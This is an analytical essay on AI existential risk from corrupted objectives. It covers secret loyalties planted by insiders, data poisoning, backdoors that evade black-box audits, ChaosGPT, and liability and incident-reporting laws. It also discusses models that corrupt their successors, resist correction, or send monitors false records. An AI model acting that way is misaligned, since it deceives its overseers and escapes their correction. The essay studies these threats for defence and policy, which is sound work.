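Writers on extreme risks use the word "omnicidal" for people who would kill everyone if they could. The philosopher Émile Torres suggests several types of people who would press a button that destroyed the world: believers in a holy apocalypse, ecological extremists who think the planet would be better off without people, moralists who want to end all suffering, and individuals with a murderous grudge against everybody. Such people are rare. Many groups that look forward to the end of the world expect to survive it, so they are not strictly omnicidal, though they are still dangerous.

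The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how far such a group can get. It had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured many more. The sect had the motive to do more harm but lacked the skill, which is reassuring only while that skill is hard to acquire. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic now acts on the assumption that its models could significantly help people who seek chemical or biological weapons.

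In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it a list of goals that began with destroying humanity. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that had OpenAI's models plan and carry out tasks in a loop. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, posted about a Soviet hydrogen bomb on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined. It harmed nobody. The user may have meant it as a joke, and the goals were only instructions, so no training had been corrupted. But the episode showed that somebody will give an AI such a goal almost as soon as the software allows it.

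The destructive developer would go further and train a system to kill everyone. This requires less than a coup does, because death is irreversible and the system would not have to serve anyone for long or pass its aims to a successor. But killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. People live in remote places, take precautions and fight back, and humanity could recover from a disaster worse than any in its history. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the system's capability, which would have to exceed both what the developer could do alone and what all the potential survivors could do to save themselves.

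### The corrupter's own alignment problem

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a would-be ruler needs an AI system that obeys, whereas an AI takeover seems to require one that does not. Making AI obedient enough to prevent a takeover therefore also makes it useful to a tyrant. The two authors conclude that this is a tradeoff rather than a dilemma, and that it is not inevitable. For example, a system aligned with everybody would in principle refuse to help some people subjugate the rest.

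A corrupter who plants a loyalty in an AI system has to make the system pursue the corrupter's goals, even in situations nobody foresaw. This is the alignment problem, which AI companies have not solved for their own goals. The corrupter has to solve it in secret, with few tests and no colleagues to ask, while the company's legitimate training may be undoing the work.

In some ways the corrupter has an easier job than the company, because loyalty to one person may be a simpler target than decent treatment of everybody. The corrupter can also use the company's methods, since techniques that make a model predictable and useful work for whoever applies them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". One form of alignment would hinder the corrupter. If a system far more capable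 than people were already determined to resist misuse, it would probably succeed, so the corrupter would have to act before such a system existed.

Some invented numbers show what the tradeoff does to the total danger. Take an extremely capable system that already meets the other conditions. Let a be the chance that the planted loyalty works as intended, m the chance that a loyal system leads to permanent tyranny, and t the chance that a disloyal one permanently takes control. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then

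a·m + (1 − a)·t

Suppose m is 0.2 and t is 0.3. A skilled corrupter with a = 0.9 creates a danger of 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21, most of it from misuse. A clumsy one with a = 0.1 creates a danger of 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, nearly all of it from misalignment. The corrupter's skill strongly affects whether a disaster would count as misuse or misalignment, but has much less effect on how likely a disaster is. Skill would affect the likelihood more if m and t were very different. For instance, if clumsy attempts nearly always failed harmlessly, t would be close to zero and only skilled corrupters would pose much danger.

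The formula treats loyalty as all or nothing, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that alignment comes in degrees. Partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act, though not for a long campaign. Imagine a plan to take and keep power that requires 50 decisions to go the plotter's way, with no second chances. A system that does what the plotter wants 99% of the time would complete it with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. At 90% the probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Yet the 90% system would carry out a single order nine times in ten. (Real plotters can correct some mistakes, so the contrast would be less extreme.)

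For the same reason, the tradeoff does little to protect anyone from a developer who wants humanity dead. Such a developer may not care whether the system obeys, as long as it kills everyone, whereas a would-be ruler who loses control of the system has failed.

A would-be ruler might go ahead with poor odds, too. Suppose success is worth G to the corrupter, failure costs the corrupter L, and p is the chance of success. A purely selfish gambler would try if

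p·G > (1 − p)·L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

If the corrupter values ruling the world at nine times what they stand to lose (L), a chance of success just over 10% is enough to make the attempt worthwhile to them. L includes the corrupter's own life but nobody else's, so a failure that killed eight billion people would count no more in this calculation than one that killed only the corrupter.

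People who overestimate their chance of controlling a corrupted model are the most likely to try corrupting one. Suppose a hundred insiders could each tamper with a powerful model, and the true chance of keeping control is 5%. Most of them estimate it roughly correctly and leave the model alone, but one guesses 30% and goes ahead. The attempts that happen therefore come disproportionately from overconfident people, and these attempts are the most likely to end with a system that serves nobody. Overconfidence may also get these people caught early.

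### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can fairly complain that all this requires a long chain of events. If corruption has occurred and each of the five conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, all five would hold with probability

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Even with the chance of the first condition unchanged, that figure is probably too low, because the other conditions are more likely once the first is met. Companies give more capable systems more freedom and use them in more places, and a more capable system would be better at preserving its aims and preventing reversal. If capability has a 50% chance, and the remaining conditions have chances of 80%, 80%, 70% and 60%, each given the ones before it, the result is about 13%. Neither figure is a forecast. The conditions are more likely to hold together than the sceptic's figure suggests, but the sceptic is still right that the failure of any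 one would prevent the catastrophe.

The scenarios above are most likely to fail because someone detects the corrupted objective. If that happened before release, the harm in most of them would be limited to bad publicity. Forethought guesses in its note that testers could probably catch a secret loyalty today just by questioning the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to urge users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Tests that looked only at the models' answers mostly missed the loyalty, and did better but still poorly when the testers knew which politician to ask about. Inspecting the training data did reveal poisoned examples, even when they made up a small share of it. These were small models with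 a narrow loyalty, and a loyalty that operated all the time might be easier to notice.

Another doubt is whether anyone would need to corrupt an objective. According to the note, AI companies probably cannot yet reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with an altered one, which would probably be easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes two routes to power besides secret loyalty: AI that openly obeys an institution's leaders, and exclusive access to very powerful models. A president or chief executive with either can misuse AI without touching the training data. This is a good argument for not treating poisoning as the main danger, but it is less reassuring about existential risk as a whole, since the easier routes lead to the same outcome.

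### Many small corruptions

All of these scenarios involve one system, or one family of systems, that does something enormous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions people rely on, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, involves no superintelligence, only a combination of manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and collapsing trust.

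Corrupted training could contribute to a decline of this kind. Among Kasirzadeh's examples of how trouble spreads is data corruption that cascades through shared training pipelines. Sharing matters a great deal. Suppose ten banks each use an AI model to detect fraud, and each model has a 1% chance of containing a serious corruption. If the banks trained their models separately, the chance that all ten fail is

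0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is as good as never. If all ten adapted the same general model and inherited its flaws, the chance is 1%. The expected number of corrupted models is 0.1 either way, so a regulator who only counted incidents would see no difference. A customer who hoped to move to a sound bank would.

Models trained on other models' output can also amplify an error. One corrupted model produces false or subtly slanted text, a second model trains on it, and people publish the second model's output. Each step makes the original falsehood look better supported.

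It is hard to say whether these failures could lead to collapse. People respond to failures, as Google's engineers did when attackers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and email remained usable. Frequent small corruptions might even make society safer by teaching developers to check their data before models become more powerful. The accumulative view requires damage to build up faster than people repair it, perhaps because each failure also weakens the people and institutions that would make the repairs. Kasirzadeh's thought experiment describes how this might happen, but it cannot show how likely it is.

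Each person involved would bear little of the blame. The protester who floods the web with false medical claims, the contractor who sells fake ratings and the criminal who fine-tunes a model for scams have each misused AI or corrupted its training, but none of them wants civilisation to collapse, and stopping any one of them would change almost nothing. Their separate acts might count as misuse, but the collapse would be closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

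## What the classification changes in practice

The choice between "misuse" and other labels matters in practice only where it would change what engineers, courts or regulators do. For example, prosecuting contractors who sell fake ratings would not fix a mistyped reward formula, and testing the formula more carefully would not deter the contractors.

### Where a motive came from and what it is

A classification of hidden motives in AI models, proposed in April 2026, separates a motive's origin from its content, two things people tend to confuse. Either somebody planted the motive or it arose by accident in training. Its content may be loyalty to a particular principal or some other aim.

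| | Loyalty to a particular principal | Some other aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | An employee of an AI company tampers with training so that the model serves the employee | An extremist poisons training data to give the model an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward makes the model loyal to the company's chief executive | The model comes to value its own survival for its own sake |

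Most discussion is about planted loyalties or about accidental aims other than loyalty. Accidental loyalties and planted ideologies are less likely but possible. Models learn from many stories about loyalty to one's maker, so a model could acquire such a loyalty without anyone planting it. A chief executive who discovered it would have no plan for using it and might well report it. Planted ideologies are probably rare because few people with access to a company's training runs hold an extreme ideology, whereas many want to advance their own interests.

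For defence, where a model's motive came from matters more than what the motive is. A planted motive has to enter the training process from outside, so developers can guard the ways in, and whoever uses one may leave a record in a log or a dataset. The corrupter also has a job, a reputation or freedom to lose, so the prospect of punishment may deter them. But a human corrupter can also find out how a developer tests its models and prepare for those tests.

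An accidental motive has no author to deter or dismiss, and nobody has designed it to get past an audit. If it came from ordinary training, however, its cause may still be present in the next training run and produce something similar. The sign error doesn't carry this risk, because correcting the sign removes it for good.

A model that corrupts its successor is also hard to classify. The new model's motive came from outside, and the older model may have left traces, as a human saboteur might. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, accordingly lists misaligned AI among the four main threats, along with foreign states, insiders and terrorists. If caught, such a model would face retraining, modification or decommissioning. It is unclear whether that prospect would deter it, and retiring one copy would achieve little if the others had the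 same disposition.

### A short list of suspects

A stronger argument, published in May 2026, is that planted loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Much of the case is that an accidental aim could be almost anything, while a loyalty has to be to somebody, and only so many people could plant one and do great harm with it. The estimate is about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials of powerful states and the leaders of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. An auditor could go through the names and check whether the model treats any of them differently. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar point, calling the existence of specific principals a "tractable defensive foothold".

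Experiments by Lamerton and Roger showed that auditors can do poorly even when they know whom to ask about. A short list of names is therefore useful only if auditors also have a better test.

The length of the list also matters. Suppose a test detects a real loyalty 30% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent name 1% of the time. The expected numbers of false alarms are

25 names: 25 × 0.01 = 0.25

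2,000 names: 2,000 × 0.01 = 20

An alarm is worth taking seriously when there are 25 names to check, but with 2,000 the auditors would have to investigate about 20 innocent people and would have a 70% chance of having missed the guilty one.

Some principals would not be on either list. The estimate concerns people who might use a loyal model to take power, so it would not include a supplier like Northgate. It also would not help when the training objective is an ideology or a wish to kill everybody, since neither has a principal.

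The rest of the argument is stronger against some corrupters than others. If one company's model is secretly loyal to a particular person, its competitors' models probably are not, so customers can have the models check one another's work. That assumption is reasonable for a disloyal employee, who works at only one company, but less so for an outside poisoner, because several developers may copy the same web pages. The check would also fail if one company got so far ahead that no other model could understand what its model was doing, which, according to the argument itself, is more likely than not.

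A saboteur at a company that has automated its research would probably have to instruct an AI system in ordinary language, and the company could monitor those instructions. Monitoring might well catch an employee, but it would not catch a model that corrupts its successor without being asked. It also depends on the honesty of whoever runs it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

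A company can also dismiss a saboteur, a remedy it doesn't have when training goes wrong by accident. But the company has to find the right person. If a model is loyal to the company's chief executive, the chief executive or an admirer might have caused this deliberately, or it might have happened by accident.

The claim that planted loyalties are "strictly easier" to deal with than accidental motives is therefore too strong. They are probably easier when the corrupter is an ordinary employee whom the company's leaders want to catch. They may be harder when the leaders are involved, which is the case most likely to lead to lasting power. Planted and accidental motives also differ less than the argument suggests once a model is in service. To survive later training, a planted loyalty would have to make the model resist correction, which is what people who study accidental misalignment fear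 most.

### Safety and security

Engineers made a similar distinction, between safety and security, long before anyone worried about AI. Safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from enemies. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a message that may be damaged on its way to the recipient.

Their example works just as well for a file of human ratings. Suppose the file contains the ratings 4, 2, 5 and 3. They add up to 14, and the computer stores the last digit of the total, 4, as a checksum. If a faulty disk turns the 5 into a 6, the total becomes 15, which does not match the stored digit, and the computer reports an error. A saboteur who changes the 5 to a 1 can also change the stored digit to 0, and everything matches. To stop the saboteur, the company can use an authentication code, which it calculates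 from the file together with a secret key:

S = MAC(m, k)

Here m is the file, k is the key and S is the code stored with the file. Without k, the saboteur cannot compute the correct S for the altered file. The two tools are similar, but the checksum is designed for cases where whatever damages the file is not trying to avoid detection.

Neither tool would detect a dishonest rating that was in the file from the start, because the file would be exactly as the rater left it.

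*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) concludes that safety measures for language models reduce accidental harm but are not robust enough against adversaries. A checksum has the same weakness, since it catches accidental corruption but not tampering by an attacker who can recompute it.

The words "safety" and "security" are unreliable guides. In *The SEMA referential framework* (2010), Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet compared their meanings in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. In AI, Lin and colleagues put existential threats under safety and data poisoning under security. A poisoned system that threatened humanity would come under both. Lin and colleagues would probably accept this, since they stress that a security breach can cause a safety failure.

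Some safety engineers think intent matters very little for prevention. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected them from both the worm and a confused operator. Several of the measures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend to prevent tampering with AI similarly guard against both sabotage and accidents.

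| Measure | Against sabotage | Against accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recording where training data came from and how it was changed | Helps to trace planted examples | Helps to trace a faulty source |
| Requiring a second person to approve changes | Stops one employee from acting alone | Gives a colleague the chance to notice a mistake |
| Examining the finished model's behaviour and internal workings | May reveal a planted motive | May reveal an accidental one |
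| Monitoring and restricting the model in use | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Checking that the model in service is the approved one | Reveals a substituted model | Does not help if the approved model is faulty |
| Running an insider-threat programme | Deters or catches disloyal staff | Does not help |

Data records are one measure that serves both purposes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend noting which model wrote each piece of artificial training text, because a model's traits can pass to its successor through text that looks harmless. The record would be just as useful whether the older model had a secret loyalty or a bad habit that nobody knew about.

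Filtering the data serves both purposes too, but it is expensive. Suppose one document in a million is poisoned, and a filter flags 99.9% of the poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. The share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned is

(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

The developer would discard about a thousand clean documents for each poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such filters can make models less capable. They consider all these defences underdeveloped and doubt that market pressure will lead companies to fund them. A developer with a limited budget would do best to start with the measures that work whatever the cause, and to spend more on the others as its models become more attractive to attackers.

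### Crimes committed through a model

Intent matters much more in criminal law. Suppose a man fills a syringe with poison, tells a nurse it contains a painkiller, and the nurse injects a patient. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the man is guilty of murder as though he had given the injection himself, and the nurse has committed no crime. The *Model Penal Code* applies the doctrine to anyone who has the state of mind the offence requires and causes an innocent or irresponsible person to carry out the act.

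An outside poisoner who uses a backdoor to attack a hospital is in the same position as the man. No legal system treats an AI model as a person, so a court might compare the model with the syringe rather than the nurse. But if the crime goes to plan, whoever corrupted the model is guilty whether it is an agent or an instrument.

The classification could matter if the model does something the corrupter did not plan. Suppose the assistant that secretly favours Northgate conceals a failed safety inspection at Northgate's factory, and an explosion kills three workers. The employee who planted the loyalty wanted contracts for the firm and never thought about inspections. Courts often hold that another person's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation between the original wrongdoing and the harm. Treating the model as a fully responsible agent could therefore help the employee's defence.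 The employee would lose that argument if the model were treated as a tool, or as an agent not responsible for its motives because somebody implanted them. The employee could still argue that the deaths were too remote from anything they intended.

An employee who tampers with a model is harder to prosecute than an outsider who breaks in to make the same change. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has decided whether this law covers employees who subvert a model using access that the company gave them.

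The sign error is a crime only if it shows the gross carelessness that criminal negligence requires and a statute makes the resulting harm an offence.

### Carelessness, and who comes in between

Most victims would want compensation, and they would usually have to get it from the developer because the poisoner may be anonymous or poor. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm.

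The American judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost $10,000 to have somebody watch an overnight training run, and there is one chance in a thousand that an undetected sign error will cause $100 million of damage. Then P · L is $100,000, and leaving the run unattended is negligent. For a small research model that could do at most $1 million of damage, P · L is only $1,000, and leaving it unattended is reasonable.

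No other wrongdoer is involved when the programmer's mistake causes harm, and the programmer was doing their job, so the company would have to answer for any negligence. If an outsider poisoned the data, the developer could also argue that the crime was an intervening cause, which is an event between a defendant's carelessness and the harm that can relieve the defendant of liability if it was unforeseeable. But courts tend to reject this defence when the defendant's carelessness was a failure to guard against such a crime. A hotel that leaves its bedroom doors without locks, for example, cannot put all the blame on the thief. Since researchers have shown publicly that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, a developer would find it hard to call poisoning unforeseeable. A developer that filtered its data and tested its model as well as anyone could reasonably expect would have a better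 defence, which is that it was not negligent.

The disloyal employee falls between these cases. Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but this liability may not cover sabotage for private gain. The victim could instead argue that the company was careless in supervising the employee, for instance by letting one person change the training data without approval.

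Under American product liability law, a victim of the sign error may not need to prove negligence. The law distinguishes a defect in a product's design from a manufacturing defect, in which the product departs from its intended design. A bad objective chosen in good faith looks like a design defect, so a court would weigh the design's risks against its benefits. A corrupted objective looks more like a manufacturing defect, for which the maker is liable however careful it was. The analogy is imperfect, because a manufacturing defect typically affects one unit or one batch, while the sign error affects every copy of the model. Courts have also not settled how far a model counts as a product.

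None of these rules works well for existential risk. If a developer owns $100 billion and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is

0.001 × $10,000,000,000,000 = $10 billion

but the most the developer can expect to lose is

0.001 × $100,000,000,000 = $100 million

The threat of a lawsuit would justify only a hundredth of the spending that the danger warrants. If the catastrophe were extinction, no one would be left to sue. Legal rules for harm on that scale have to apply before it occurs, so the size of the potential harm matters more than whether it counts as misuse.

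### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and companies might escape them by having software do what a person would have done. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should prevent this by holding the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. They reason that current AI systems act on people's behalf and create risks for others but have no intentions in the human sense.

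One proposal is that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Another is that, where the law requires proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human being, courts instead require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use the program. Stricter existing standards would still apply, so a company that used AI to manage other people's money would owe them the same high degree of care as a human manager.

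Ayres and Balkin argue that lenient, subjective standards exist mainly to protect human freedom. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, because people who feared being sued over honest mistakes might keep quiet. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and can't be scared into keeping quiet.

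The proposal suits corrupted objectives well. Ayres and Balkin's duty of care covers choosing material for training and fine-tuning, filtering and testing, and updating the system as new threats appear. They also hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, so on their view a developer could not escape liability merely by showing that a poisoned model was a case of misuse. They would divide responsibility among the companies that train a model, fine-tune it and offer it to the public according to what each contributed.

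Their approach is less satisfying when everybody has been careful. A model with a well-hidden loyalty might pass every test that a reasonable developer would run, and the victim would then have a claim only against whoever corrupted it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill for US states that would close this gap for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so it would hardly matter to them whether the cause was deliberate poisoning or a typing mistake.

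A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which like the first is not law, covers product liability. It treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". A criminal who fine-tunes an open model alters it substantially. But criminals are known to do this, so the change may be foreseeable, and the original developer might still count as the manufacturer.

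Other lawyers want courts to take the model's own conduct more seriously. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents persist in their goals and develop new strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional, without giving the system rights or legal personality. A model that schemes for Northgate would presumably be a better candidate for this treatment than one that recommends the firm whenever it sees a code. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* goes further, arguing that AI systems should have legal duties of their own. It warns that courts may overlook important differences if they handle AI cases by pretending that a human acted.

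For Northgate's victims, the duty of loyalty, one of the oldest in the law, may matter more than any theory of intention. It requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a hypothetical shopping assistant that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one, because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty. The customer loses $25 and has the same complaint whether the company made the deal openly at a board meeting or an employee secretly planted the preference, although only the employee's version is a corrupted objective.

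### What developers must report

Most of the rules that now apply to advanced AI require developers to publish their precautions and report incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online collection of AI laws, sets out four kinds of critical safety incident:

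- unauthorised access to, copying of or changes to a model's internal numbers, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if death or injury results
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The definition thus covers both misuse and misalignment,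 as most people would use those terms. It has no separate provision for existential risk and doesn't need one, because a developer would already have to report any such incident that caused more than 50 deaths.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will use the same four kinds of incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align the act with California's law. According to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers will have to report incidents much faster than in California, and the reporting period will begin once they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

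The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay and to protect those models from cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply and includes reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
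| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Act in force; code voluntary |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| One death caused by a faulty model | Report only if it fits one of the four kinds | Same as California | Report |

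*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, cautions that the Act's reporting duty has important limitations. It argues that serious incidents may go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

These laws address prevention less fully. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover risks from models that get around oversight inside the company, which could include a model that corrupts its successor. The required topics do not include the integrity of training data, which the outside poisoner would corrupt, or of reward code, where the sign error would occur. A company could therefore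 comply without covering either, though a careful one would cover both.

California's law helps with one of the hardest cases, corruption by a company's own leaders. It protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers, though they need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

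Whether a corruption was deliberate can decide whether a developer has to report it. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to advise on doses, and a patient dies because the model recommends ten times too much of a drug. If an employee caused the error by altering the model's weights without permission, California requires the developer to report it within 15 days. If an authorised engineer instead typed the wrong sign into the reward, and training produced exactly the same weights, the developer probably has no duty to report it. Nobody made an unauthorised change, one death is well below the catastrophic threshold, and the model neither deceived anyone nor obviously escaped control. This is strange, because other developers could learn at least as much from the engineer's mistake as from the deliberate change.

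The rule is harder to apply to the outside poisoner, who changed some web pages. The developer's own authorised training run then changed the model's weights, so a court could reasonably decide either way whether the poisoner modified the model without authorisation.

In other cases the cause makes no difference. Suppose a model used inside an AI company sends its monitors false records so that it can keep running a forbidden experiment, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California requires the developer to report it even if nobody is hurt, and the developer need not first find out whether an employee planted the tendency to deceive, a poisoner planted it or it arose by accident.

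The cause may matter again in deciding who is liable for the harm. New York's law expressly lets large developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would leave less room for that argument. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, a company would have to compensate the victims of a sign error and also those of a poisoned model, even if it proved that the poisoner intended the model's actions.
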